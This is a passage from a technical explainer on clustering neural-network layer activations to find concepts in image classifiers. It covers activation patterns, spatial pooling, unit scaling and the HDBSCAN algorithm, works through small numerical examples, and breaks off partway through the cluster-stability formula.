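# Clustering layer activations to find concepts in image classifiers and to compare models

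## What does it mean to group images by a layer's activation pattern?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "moving van". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with constants, called weights, that come from training on labelled pictures. A trained network can have more than a hundred million weights, and nobody can tell from them which properties of a picture affect the label.

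Researchers therefore often look at intermediate results. They run several thousand images through a trained network, record the numbers that one layer produces for each image (its activations), and use a clustering program to group images with similar activations. If one group contains only butterflies and another only objects cut out on a white background, then by that layer the network has computed something that distinguishes these images from the rest, even though "white background" was never one of its labels. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) built a general tool on this idea and named the groups neural activation patterns.

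### From a picture to a list of numbers

The links of the chain are layers. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, write a classifier as a series of functions, each of which takes the output of the one before:

$$f^{(l)}(x) = g^{(l)}(\dots g^{(2)}(g^{(1)}(x)))$$

Here $x$ is the picture as a list of pixel values, $g^{(l)}$ is layer $l$, and $f^{(l)}(x)$ is the output after $l$ layers. The last layer returns one number for each possible label, and the classifier outputs the label with the largest number.

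In practice, the word "layer" is less precisely defined than the formula suggests. Krug notes in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that some software counts a weighted sum and the activation function that follows it (a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) as two layers, while other software counts them as one. A "layer" can also be a prefabricated block containing several layers. As a result, "layer 5" may refer to different depths in different studies.

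A unit is one component of a layer's output. Other authors write neuron, filter or feature for much the same thing. In a fully connected layer, where every unit draws on every number of the previous layer, a unit gives a single value per picture. In a convolutional layer it gives a whole grid of values, because the layer slides a small filter across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Krug explains the operation on a small grid of numbers, and an even smaller one will do, with a three-by-three input and a two-by-two filter:

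$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&4\\0&2&5\\1&0&3\end{pmatrix} \;\text{with filter}\; \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} \;\text{gives}\; \begin{pmatrix}4&14\\2&11\end{pmatrix}$$

The 4 in the top left corner is 1×0 + 0×1 + 0×0 + 2×2. This filter responds most strongly at the top right, where the output is 14. The output is a map, since each position in it corresponds to a region of the input. A real convolutional layer has many filters, often hundreds, and each produces its own map. Each map is called a channel and counts as one unit.

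The activation vector is the list of values that all the units in a layer produce for one image. For a convolutional layer, this is a list of maps. Most studies first reduce each map to one number, such as its mean (7.75 in the example above), so that an image with a bird on the left and an image with a bird on the right give similar vectors.

### The networks and picture sets that recur

Nearly all the examples in this literature use one of four families of network. VGG networks are plain stacks of small convolutional filters. Inception networks run filters of several sizes side by side and join the resulting maps. ResNets add the input of each block of layers to its output, which made it practical to train networks with fifty or more layers. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them, so their layers output a list of numbers for each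 patch instead of a map for each channel. All four families appeared between 2014 and 2020, and most of the models whose activations researchers have clustered are small by current standards.

The pictures come mostly from four collections. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs, birds and trucks. The version of ImageNet that researchers usually train classifiers on has about 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes, many as narrow as a single bird species. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled with attributes such as hair colour.

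### When two pictures count as close

Once every picture is a vector, "alike" needs a measure. The commonest is Euclidean distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance carried over to many dimensions:

$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the values of unit $i$ for the two pictures. Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors and compares their directions; it equals one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

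The choice of distance measure matters. Krug illustrates this with three vectors, (1.0, 1.2), (2.0, 1.0) and (1.4, 2.0). Their Euclidean distances lie between 0.89 and 1.17, while their cosine distances are all below 0.13, because vectors without negative entries point into the same quadrant. Subtracting the average of the three vectors from each leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged but raises the cosine distances to between 1.29 and 1.69. Bäuerle and colleagues use Euclidean distance, after rescaling the units so that one with a wide range of values does not dominate the others.

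For familiar things, closeness of this kind seems to correspond to something a person would recognise. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, took 100 pictures each of cats, dogs and cars and collected the activation vectors just before the final layer of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 (2,048 numbers per vector) and MobileNetV2 (1,280). In both networks, pictures of the same kind lay closer together than pictures of different kinds, and cats and dogs lay closer to each other than either did to cars.

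Other results from Ponde and colleagues suggest that some distinctions people draw may have no counterpart in the distances between activations. People can easily tell microscope images from photographs of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, but neither is an ImageNet class, and neither produced activations as uniform as those of the cats, dogs and cars. Activations for Turkish roads differed measurably from those for Indian roads, but those for sleeping and standing cats were nearly identical. For these last two comparisons, they measured how far each picture's activations depart from a class average, which is not quite what a clustering program uses, and they call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive".

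### Sorting pictures without labels

Clustering methods divide a collection into groups whose members are closer to one another than to members of other groups. Some methods require the user to choose the number of groups in advance, while others identify dense regions and leave points outside them ungrouped.

A layer's activations can be arranged in a table with one row for each image and one column for each unit. Bäuerle and colleagues group the rows, so each cluster is a set of images. Some researchers group the columns instead, to find units that respond to the same things. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) groups the filters of a ResNet-18 this way and uses "activation vector" to mean a column, which holds one filter's values across all the images. Readers therefore need to check whether a paper uses the term for a row or a column.

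The clustering program never receives the class labels; people use them afterwards to interpret the clusters. A cluster can therefore contain images from several classes, or only some of the images from one class. In the first convolutional layer of a small MNIST network, Bäuerle and colleagues found separate clusters for the digit 1 written upright, leaning left and leaning right, although all three had the same label.

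Probe images are the images fed to the trained network to collect activations. Any images can be used, including ones from outside the training set. However, a property absent from the probe images cannot appear as a cluster, even if the network has learned it.

### The cluster, the concept and the network's use of it

Three claims are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that these pictures form a cluster, that the network has learned the concept of a leaning stroke, and that the network classifies by the lean of the stroke.

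A program calculates which pictures belong in a cluster, and the concept is what people say those pictures have in common. People usually have some choice in naming it. For example, a cluster of yellow butterflies may have formed because of the yellow, the wings or the flowers behind them. Bäuerle and colleagues caution that annotators can agree on a concept that does not match what the network responds to.

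Even a well-named concept may not affect the network's answers. In the digit example, the 1s differ in how much their strokes slant, but they all have the same label, so later layers may well discard that information.

To show that a network uses a property, someone has to change the property and see whether the output changes. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, did this with a small network they had trained to tell cats from dogs. They had added a coloured patch to 90% of the training pictures, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network labelled 96.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When they randomised the patch colours, its accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, so its answers must have depended on the patch. When they clustered the activations, the clusters split almost entirely by patch colour, but that alone would have shown only that the colour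 affects the activations. Kroeger and Bindschaedler say that their method finds statistical correlations and does not guarantee causation.

### Three things called NAP

Three lines of research use the abbreviation NAP to mean different things. An invented example shows how much these meanings differ. A layer has three units, and its activation vectors for two pictures of cats are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0).

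Bäuerle and colleagues define a neural activation pattern as a group of images with similar vectors. The two cats are 0.99 apart, which is far on this scale, so they would probably be in different groups.

Krug's NAPs are neuron activation profiles. The researcher chooses the groups beforehand, for instance all pictures with the same label, and averages the activations within each:

$$\mathrm{NAP}_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G} f^{(l)}(x)$$

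where $G$ is the group and $|G|$ the number of pictures in it. For the two cats the profile is (0.55, 0.45, 0), which resembles neither of them very closely. The model for this procedure is brain research, where averaging many recordings of the response to one stimulus removes the noise. It suits sound as well as pictures: the experiments in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) average over all inputs that contain the same phoneme. So a profile describes a group that somebody already had in mind, whereas clustering starts from the activations and yields the groups. Krug is aware of what averaging can hide. Musical instruments, she notes, have no visual feature in common, and an average over all of them washes out whatever is characteristic of each. One of her remedies is to split such a group by clustering it first, and at that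 point the two methods meet.

In the remaining sense, used in software verification and monitoring, an activation pattern shows only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. Both cats then have the same pattern of on, on, off.

Cheng and colleagues used such patterns to build a monitor for a classifier. It stores the on/off patterns of all correctly classified training pictures and raises a warning when a new picture's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than a set number of neurons. With a tolerance of two neurons on MNIST, the monitor flagged 0.6% of the validation pictures. The classifier had misclassified about 32% of the flagged pictures, compared with 1.19% of all validation pictures.

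Geng, Le and colleagues introduced their own "neural activation patterns" in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), four months after Bäuerle and colleagues. Their pattern is a pair of sets, the neurons that must be on and the neurons that must be off. They use it for proofs, in which a verification program checks whether every possible input that fits the pattern receives the right label. Later definitions vary slightly. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), the pattern records a state for every neuron in the network. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), it is a list of true and false values, and a network with $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ such lists.

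The distinction is not strict, because on/off patterns can themselves be clustered. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes grouping inputs by the number of neurons on which their patterns differ. Calling a group of images with similar activation vectors at one layer an "activation cluster" avoids most of the confusion.

### What people want to find out

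People cluster a layer's activations mainly to find out three things: what the layer has learned to distinguish, whether two models, perhaps with quite different architectures, group the same images together, and whether the training data is skewed. Bäuerle and colleagues found skewed data after a late layer of a ResNet produced a cluster of images of people holding up fish. They checked ImageNet's training images of the tench, a freshwater fish, and found that almost all of them show someone holding it.

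## Why look at the whole layer instead of its most active neurons?

The most common way to find out what a layer has learned is to examine one unit at a time. The researcher runs the probe images through the network, sorts them by how strongly the unit responds, and looks at the top ten or so. If they all show bicycle wheels, the unit probably detects wheels.

A related technique, activation maximization, makes a new picture. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes a procedure in which a program starts from random pixels, calculates how changing each pixel's colour would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the colours to raise the activation, and repeats. The result is usually unrecognisable unless the researcher adds rules that favour natural-looking pictures.

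Bäuerle and colleagues object that both techniques use only the highest activations of single units, but a layer can also represent something by a combination of units, even when none of them is at its maximum.

### A layer with three units

An invented example shows how a list of top images can miss such a combination. A layer has three units, and six probe images give these activations:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
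|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

Image A has the highest activation on unit 1, B on unit 2 and C on unit 3. Someone who looks only at the top image for each unit never sees D, E or F. Yet these three form the only tight group in the table. They lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.06 of one another and at least 0.65 from every other image.

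A longer list would help here, because D, E and F come second to fourth for both unit 1 and unit 2. With 10,000 probe images, though, hundreds might score above 0.6 on unit 1, and a list of ten would then miss D. Even on a list long enough to include it, D would look like a weaker example of whatever A shows. The researcher would have to compare the two lists to notice that the same three images appear on both, which amounts to looking at several units together.

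### The evidence for single units

Top-image lists would be good enough if each unit stood for one concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how close real networks come to this. They assembled a picture collection called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. For each unit they then highlighted the 0.5% of image positions where its activation was highest, and compared the highlighted area with the labelled area:

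$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Here $M_k$ is the area that unit $k$ highlights in an image, $L_c$ is the area labelled with concept $c$, and the sums run over the images. The score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because highlighting a small area limits the score. If a unit highlights 0.5% of all positions and the concept covers 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1 even when every highlighted position is correct.

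Human raters checked the labels on AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, here trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. For 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, the raters agreed with descriptions that people had written earlier. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those 194 units, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the first group accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few names for the simple patterns found there.

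A layer's original units match nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures of units do. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the layer's activation space, which replaced its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation lost no information, and the rest of the network could in principle work exactly as before, but the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units had. Some earlier work had reported that random mixtures looked just as meaningful as the original units.

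A rotation can change the units' lists without changing the clusters. In the three-unit example, suppose we replace the first two units with two mixtures of them, one of which is their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$. D, E and F score about 0.85 on this new unit and A and B only 0.64, so the group that no list showed before is now at the top of one. The distances between the six images don't change, so neither do clusters based on Euclidean distance, unless the program first rescales each unit separately, as Bäuerle and colleagues do. Clustering can therefore find a group whether or not a single unit represents it, but it doesn't use the alignment that Bau and colleagues found.

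Bau, Zhu and colleagues had so far studied what units respond to. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also examined whether the network needs those units. It used a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. With a slightly different threshold and a larger list of concepts than before, it found units in that layer that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels included airfields and hangars but no aeroplanes. A threshold on this unit's activation distinguished ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

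Then they switched units off by forcing their output to zero. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes dropped from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Without the 20 most important units, it dropped to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 and switched off the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Across all the scene classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

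This is good evidence that single units can be interpretable and important. It also shows that units work together, since the network recognises a ski resort from about twenty of them.

*Network Dissection* ranked ResNet as the most interpretable of the networks it compared, but *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in ResNet, only a small fraction of units score above 4% for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some of the unmatched units may respond to things that Broden has no label for.

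### The evidence for combinations

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, begin with a counting argument: a layer usually has far fewer channels than a network needs concepts to make sense of a complex scene, so at least some concepts must be combinations of channels. To measure how far this goes, they gave a program pictures with and without a given concept and let it learn how much weight to put on each unit:

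$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\, \bar a_k(x)\Big)$$

where $\bar a_k(x)$ is the mean of unit $k$'s map for picture $x$, $w_k$ is the weight that the program learns for that unit, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability that the concept is present. They did this for 1,189 Broden concepts, mainly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and compared the result with the best single unit. A similar procedure tested how well the units could outline the concept in the picture.

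In the last convolutional layer, the combination matched or beat the best single unit for 88.1% of concepts when detecting them and 75.7% when outlining them. For some colours, it did up to four times as well.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a combination can always match the best single unit by giving every other unit a weight of zero. It should therefore do worse only when training goes wrong. Fong and Vedaldi found roughly this. Of the 133 concepts that the combination detected less well than the best single unit in the last layer, 103 had at most 20 training pictures showing the concept.

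The number of units needed is more informative. When Fong and Vedaldi limited how many units the program could use, detection of scenes stopped improving at around 15 units, and detection of most other kinds of concept levelled off by 50. Outlining worked best with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Single units therefore didn't fully capture these concepts.

Units also respond to several concepts. One in the last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the units were each the best available detector for at least 20 concepts. No single one of those concepts sums up the images that activate such a unit most.

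Fong and Vedaldi also looked beyond the most active images, which had made the single units look more reliable than they were. In many photographs of dogs, the best single dog unit highlighted nothing because its activation never reached the threshold. When they sampled pictures from each tenth of the range of non-zero scores, the combination of units gave sensible outlines of dogs and aeroplanes across almost the whole range, while the single unit did so only near the top.

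The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Fong and Vedaldi found that, for about 82% of the concepts tested in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, how well a unit outlined the concept alone correlated significantly with how much positive weight it received in the combination. A unit that *Network Dissection* labels "dog" may well be the largest contributor to a group of units that together detect dogs.

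### Several kinds of picture on one list

Even a list for a single unit may contain more than one kind of picture. The output unit for "grocery store" has to respond to shelves of produce, a cashier and a shopfront. Activation maximization tends to blend these into one incoherent picture. Nguyen and colleagues set out to solve this problem in 2016.

They collected activation vectors for the roughly 1,300 training images of a class from a late layer with 4,096 units. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions and divided the images into ten clusters with k-means, a method that needs the number of groups in advance. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre and started activation maximization from this blurred average. The grocery-store unit then yielded separate pictures of produce and shopfronts, and the bell-pepper unit yielded red, green and yellow peppers.

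For units inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated each unit most strongly. The clusters looked much alike in the first two layers but differed more and more from the third layer on. One unit in the sixth layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and the researchers could not determine whether it mixes separate things or represents something like "underwater". They chose to use ten clusters per class, so that number doesn't show that each class contains ten kinds of picture. They describe finding the true number as an open problem.

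Their method already depends on the rest of the layer. All 1,000 images activate the chosen unit strongly, so it is mainly the other values in the activation vector that separate turtles from divers.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use clustering as one step in an automatic procedure for naming units. They discard units without a clear preference, keeping those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times the median. For each remaining unit, they take the top 20 images, crop them to the region that activates the unit most, and cluster the crops, using a measure of cluster quality to choose the number of clusters. They then use CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, to propose two descriptions for each cluster.

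In the last step, Ji and colleagues test those descriptions. They use a text-to-image model to generate new pictures from each one, then count how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original probe images did. For one unit in a ResNet-18, 98% of the pictures generated from "curly dense coat" exceeded this threshold, compared with only 26% of those from "small round beards", although both descriptions came from the unit's top images.

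On a ResNet-50, the average rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. Part of that lead comes from a verification step that discards descriptions scoring below the initial average and then recalculates the average from the rest. The rate fell to 72.9% without verification and to 81.5% without clustering, so checking the proposed names helped more than separating the kinds of picture on a list.

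### Earlier ways of viewing a layer

Several tools showed many units at once before the work of Bäuerle and colleagues. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built one, *ActiVis*, for engineers at Facebook. It displays a table with a column for each unit and a row for each input the user picks, such as an image or a text. A row can also show the average over a subset of inputs. By default, each class is a subset, and users can define others by rule, such as all images in which an object detector has found a dog.

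In the main example in *ActiVis*, an imagined user has a network that sorts text questions into six types. She notices that it misclassifies many questions about numbers as requests for a description. Many of these begin with "What is", so she defines a subset of such questions and compares its average activations with those of the six types. She knew which subset to define only because she already suspected that the wording caused the errors.

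Summit, a later tool by Hohman and colleagues, finds important units for a class and traces how units in successive layers are related. Bäuerle and colleagues note that it aggregates activations and focuses on the highest results, so it can still miss a pattern of moderate values. They also discuss NeuroCartography, which clusters units with similar activation maps. This can reveal redundant units, but it doesn't show the user which images produce similar activations across the layer.

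*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also groups units, but it clusters image patches first. For each unit that matters to a chosen class, it collects the 50 patches that activate the unit most and clusters them by their average activations in the previous layer. It then groups units whose patch clusters resemble each other. In a ResNet-50 that had wrongly labelled some images as bees, this method found one group of units for pink petals and another for green backgrounds. Switching off either group changed the predictions drastically, while switching off random units made little difference. Unlike a display of images, this tests how the units affect predictions. But the method still uses only the patches that activate each unit most, so it can leave out images such as D, E and F before clustering begins.

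Another approach draws the layer as a map. Programs such as t-SNE and UMAP place each image as a dot on a plane and try to keep images with similar activation vectors close together. The map covers all the images, including those with moderate activations, but it loses much of the information in the vectors. For example, a layer with 2,048 units can represent 2,049 points that are all equally far apart, but a plane can fit only three. Bäuerle and colleagues add that viewers must judge by eye where one group ends and the next begins. The Activation Atlas, a 2019 project, avoids that judgment by laying a grid over the map and drawing a synthetic picture for the average activations in each cell. However, the grid determines the cell borders, which can cut through a natural group. Bäuerle and colleagues instead cluster the activation vectors themselves, before any reduction to two dimensions.

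### From an incomplete list to a concept

The three-unit example proves that top-image lists can miss a tight group, and the dog photographs in *Net2Vec* show that a single unit in a real network can miss many examples of its concept. Neither result shows that a tight group is a concept.

Fong and Vedaldi gave their program labels showing which pictures contained each concept, and the program only had to find weights that separated those pictures from the rest. Such weights can exist even when the pictures' activation vectors are far apart. Suppose a concept is present whenever units 1 and 2 add up to more than 1. The vectors (0.9, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) both contain the concept, yet they are 1.29 apart, farther than A is from B. Nothing about their positions would lead a clustering program to group them. Evidence that concepts are spread over several units therefore supports looking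 at the whole layer, but it does not show that clustering is the right way to do so.

The images in a cluster may also share no property that a person could name. D, E and F might be photographs of the same kind of animal, or unrelated pictures that happen to activate two units moderately. Bäuerle and colleagues observe that when each map is reduced to its mean, images can form a group because their activations are similarly low. They consider this an advantage over using the maximum, since weak responses can be informative too, but these images may have little in common except that they lack what the units respond to.

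Clustering can also miss informative images. A program that looks for dense groups would probably leave A, B and C unassigned, because each is far from every other image. Yet these images show most clearly what each unit responds to, and a list of each unit's top images would include them. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore offer their clusters as a supplement to methods that examine single units.

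## How are the clusters computed?

The software that Bäuerle and colleagues released takes a trained network, a set of probe images and the name of a layer. It runs the images through the network without changing the network's weights and records the layer's output. It then reduces each unit's map to one or two numbers, brings all the units to a common scale and clusters the resulting vectors. A viewing tool shows the clusters, beginning with those that stand out most clearly.

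### Recording one layer

The recorded activations can take up a lot of memory. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last block of a ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values, or about 100,000 numbers. The first block outputs only 256 maps, but each is 56 by 56, for a total of about 800,000 numbers. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore let users store the activations on disk.

They also limited the number of probe images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used the complete test sets of 10,000 images each. For the networks trained on ImageNet they mostly used 1% of the 1.2 million training images, about 12,000 images or a dozen per class. They required a cluster to have at least five members. A kind of picture that makes up a tenth of its class would appear only once or twice in this sample, so it could not form a cluster unless similar pictures from other classes joined it.

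### Reducing each map to one or two numbers

Spatial pooling replaces each convolutional unit's map with summary numbers that do not depend on position. Bäuerle and colleagues call this step location disentanglement and offer four versions. The table shows their results for two invented 4-by-4 maps, one with a single 8 and fifteen zeros, the other with 0.5 in every position.

| Pooling | What it measures | One 8, fifteen zeros | Sixteen values of 0.5 |
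|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Strongest response anywhere | 8 | 0.5 |
| Minimum and maximum | Range of responses | 0 and 8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Mean | Overall amount of response | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean and standard deviation | Amount and unevenness | 0.5 and 1.94 | 0.5 and 0 |

The standard deviation measures how far the values in a map typically lie from their mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}(m_p - \bar m)^2}$$

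where $m_p$ is the value at position $p$, $\bar m$ is the mean and $n$ is the number of positions. In the map with the single 8, one value lies 7.5 above the mean and fifteen lie 0.5 below it, so $s = \sqrt{(7.5^2 + 15 \times 0.5^2)/16} = \sqrt{3.75} \approx 1.94$.

A small, clear instance of a feature and a faint trace of it all over the picture can have the same mean activation. Their maximums differ clearly, but the maximum depends on a single position, so a tiny detail that activates the unit strongly can outweigh everything else in the picture. Adding the minimum helps only in layers with negative outputs, because after ReLU the minimum is zero for most maps. Bäuerle and colleagues used the mean for most of their experiments because it produced many clusters, although they found that the mean with the standard deviation gave the most clearly separated ones.

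All four versions summarise each map separately, so they discard information about which responses occurred in the same place. Suppose one unit responds to red and another to round shapes. A red ball beside a green box could give the same pooled values for both units as a green ball beside a red box of the same size. The layer's activation vectors would differ only if another unit responded to the combination.

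Pooling is optional, and the program applies it only to convolutional layers. Some small networks contain a "flatten" layer, which joins all the maps end to end into one long list. The program does not pool this list, so position still affects that layer's clusters.

Clustering can fail completely if the maps are left as they are. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) applied the 2022 procedure to a ResNet-50 and to a network that decodes radio signals. When they clustered the radio network's raw activations, without pooling or scaling, no input was assigned to a cluster. They suspect the cause is the "curse of dimensionality". Distances between points with very many coordinates tend to become nearly equal, so no region stands out as dense.

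### Bringing the units to a common scale

Without rescaling, the units with the widest ranges would dominate the Euclidean distances. This would make sense if larger activations always mattered more to the network. But the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, and a large weight can make up for a small activation. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore treat the relative importance of the units as unknown and divide each unit by its largest absolute value over the probe images:

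$$\hat a_{i,u} = \frac{a_{i,u}}{\max_j |a_{j,u}|}$$

Here $a_{i,u}$ is the value of unit $u$ for image $i$, and $j$ runs over all the probe images. Four invented images with two units show how much this can change:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, scaled | Unit 2, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| D | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 |

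Before scaling, A is 0.94 from C and 2.0 from B, so C is its nearest neighbour. But A and C differ by most of unit 2's range, while A and B have the same value for unit 2 and differ by only a fifth of unit 1's range. After scaling, A is 0.2 from B and 0.80 from C, so B is its nearest neighbour.

The result depends on the choice of probe images, because the image with the highest value for a unit sets that unit's scale. If we add a fifth image with the values (1, 10), the maximum of unit 2 becomes 10, and its scaled values for A and C shrink to 0.01 and 0.09. A is then 0.09 from C and still 0.2 from B, so C is its nearest neighbour again. Scaling also gives a unit that hardly responds to any of the images as much influence as the others.

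The formula keeps zero at zero. Bäuerle and colleagues require this because a positive activation indicates that a feature is present, a negative one often indicates the opposite feature, and zero indicates that neither is present. Another common scaling method moves each unit's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1. For a unit that runs from −2 to 8, this would turn 0 into 0.2, so an absent feature would look slightly present. The shift by itself doesn't affect the clusters, because it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, as in Krug's example of three vectors, but it matters to people who read the activation values afterwards.

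Tuononen and colleagues tried a different combination of pooling, scaling and distance. They first subtract each channel's mean from its activations and divide by its standard deviation, so that zero stands for an average response. One extreme image affects a standard deviation less than it affects a maximum. Then they describe each map by a smoothed histogram of its values:

$$\hat f(v) = \frac{1}{QH}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} K\!\left(\frac{v - \hat a_q}{H}\right), \qquad H = Q^{-1/5}$$

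$Q$ is the number of positions in the map, $\hat a_q$ is the scaled activation at position $q$, and $K$ is a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on $H$, which is about 0.57 for a 4-by-4 map. Each position adds one small bell centred on its scaled activation. The program samples the summed curve at a fixed number of evenly spaced values, leaving out the far ends, where outliers lie. It compares images by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. The sampled curve preserves much more of a map than its mean does, but it takes many more numbers per unit.

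### How HDBSCAN finds dense groups

Bäuerle and colleagues wanted a clustering method that had few settings and could handle long vectors and images that belong to no group. They ruled out methods such as k-means that need the number of clusters in advance, because nobody knows how many concepts a layer has learned. They also considered DBSCAN, which looks for areas where enough points lie within a set distance of one another. DBSCAN finds the number of clusters itself, but the right distance varies between networks and image sets.

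Bäuerle and colleagues chose HDBSCAN, which Campello, Moulavi and Sander developed from DBSCAN. In effect, it tries every distance and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances. They refer to the hdbscan software package, whose documentation divides the method into five steps.

As a simple example, suppose a single unit has the activations 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 11, 21, 22, 23 and 42 on eleven images, and we name each image by its activation. The user sets two numbers, $k$ and the minimum cluster size $m$. Here, $k$ is 2 and $m$ is 3.

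**Measuring how isolated each point is.** The core distance $\kappa(x)$ of a point, as defined by McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Image 1 has neighbours at 0 and 2, both at distance 1, so its core distance is 1. Image 11's two nearest neighbours are 7 and 6, so its core distance is 5. Image 42's is 20. (hdbscan's *API Reference* counts the point itself among the $k$, while this example does not.)

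The program then replaces the ordinary distance $d$ between two points with their mutual reachability distance:

$$d_{\text{mreach}}(x,y) = \max\{\kappa(x),\, \kappa(y),\, d(x,y)\}$$

Images 7 and 11 are 4 apart, but image 11's core distance raises this to 5. This step moves points in sparse regions away from all other points, while distances in dense regions stay small. Without it, one stray image halfway between two groups could join them.

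Next, the program builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. It can start at any point and repeatedly add the shortest link from the tree to a point outside it. The eleven images need ten links: six of length 2 and one each of length 3, 5, 10 and 20.

**Building the hierarchy.** Removing the links from longest to shortest breaks the collection into smaller and smaller pieces. If we stop at a fixed distance and keep the pieces that are large enough, we get the clusters of a slightly modified DBSCAN, as *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains. However, a distance that suits a dense group may break up a sparser one, so HDBSCAN keeps the whole hierarchy of pieces.

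Most of the breaks in a real hierarchy separate only one or two points from a large group. HDBSCAN treats a break as a true split only if both pieces have at least $m$ points. Otherwise the larger piece continues as the same cluster, and the other points drop out of it. The shorter hierarchy that results is the condensed tree. Here is the one for the eleven images, with $\lambda$, the inverse of distance, as a measure of density:

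| Link length | $\lambda$ | What happens when the link goes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | Image 42 drops out |
| 10 | 0.10 | The rest splits into P (0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 11) and Q (21, 22, 23) |
| 5 | 0.20 | Image 11 drops out of P |
| 3 | 0.33 | P splits into R (0, 1, 2) and S (5, 6, 7) |
| 2 | 0.50 | Q, R and S fall apart |

**Choosing clusters from the tree.** The program cannot return P as well as R and S, because they overlap. It needs a score to choose between them, and HDBSCAN uses the stability of a cluster:

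$$\sigma(C) = \sum_{x \in C} \big(\lambda_x - \lambda_{\text{birth}}\big)$$

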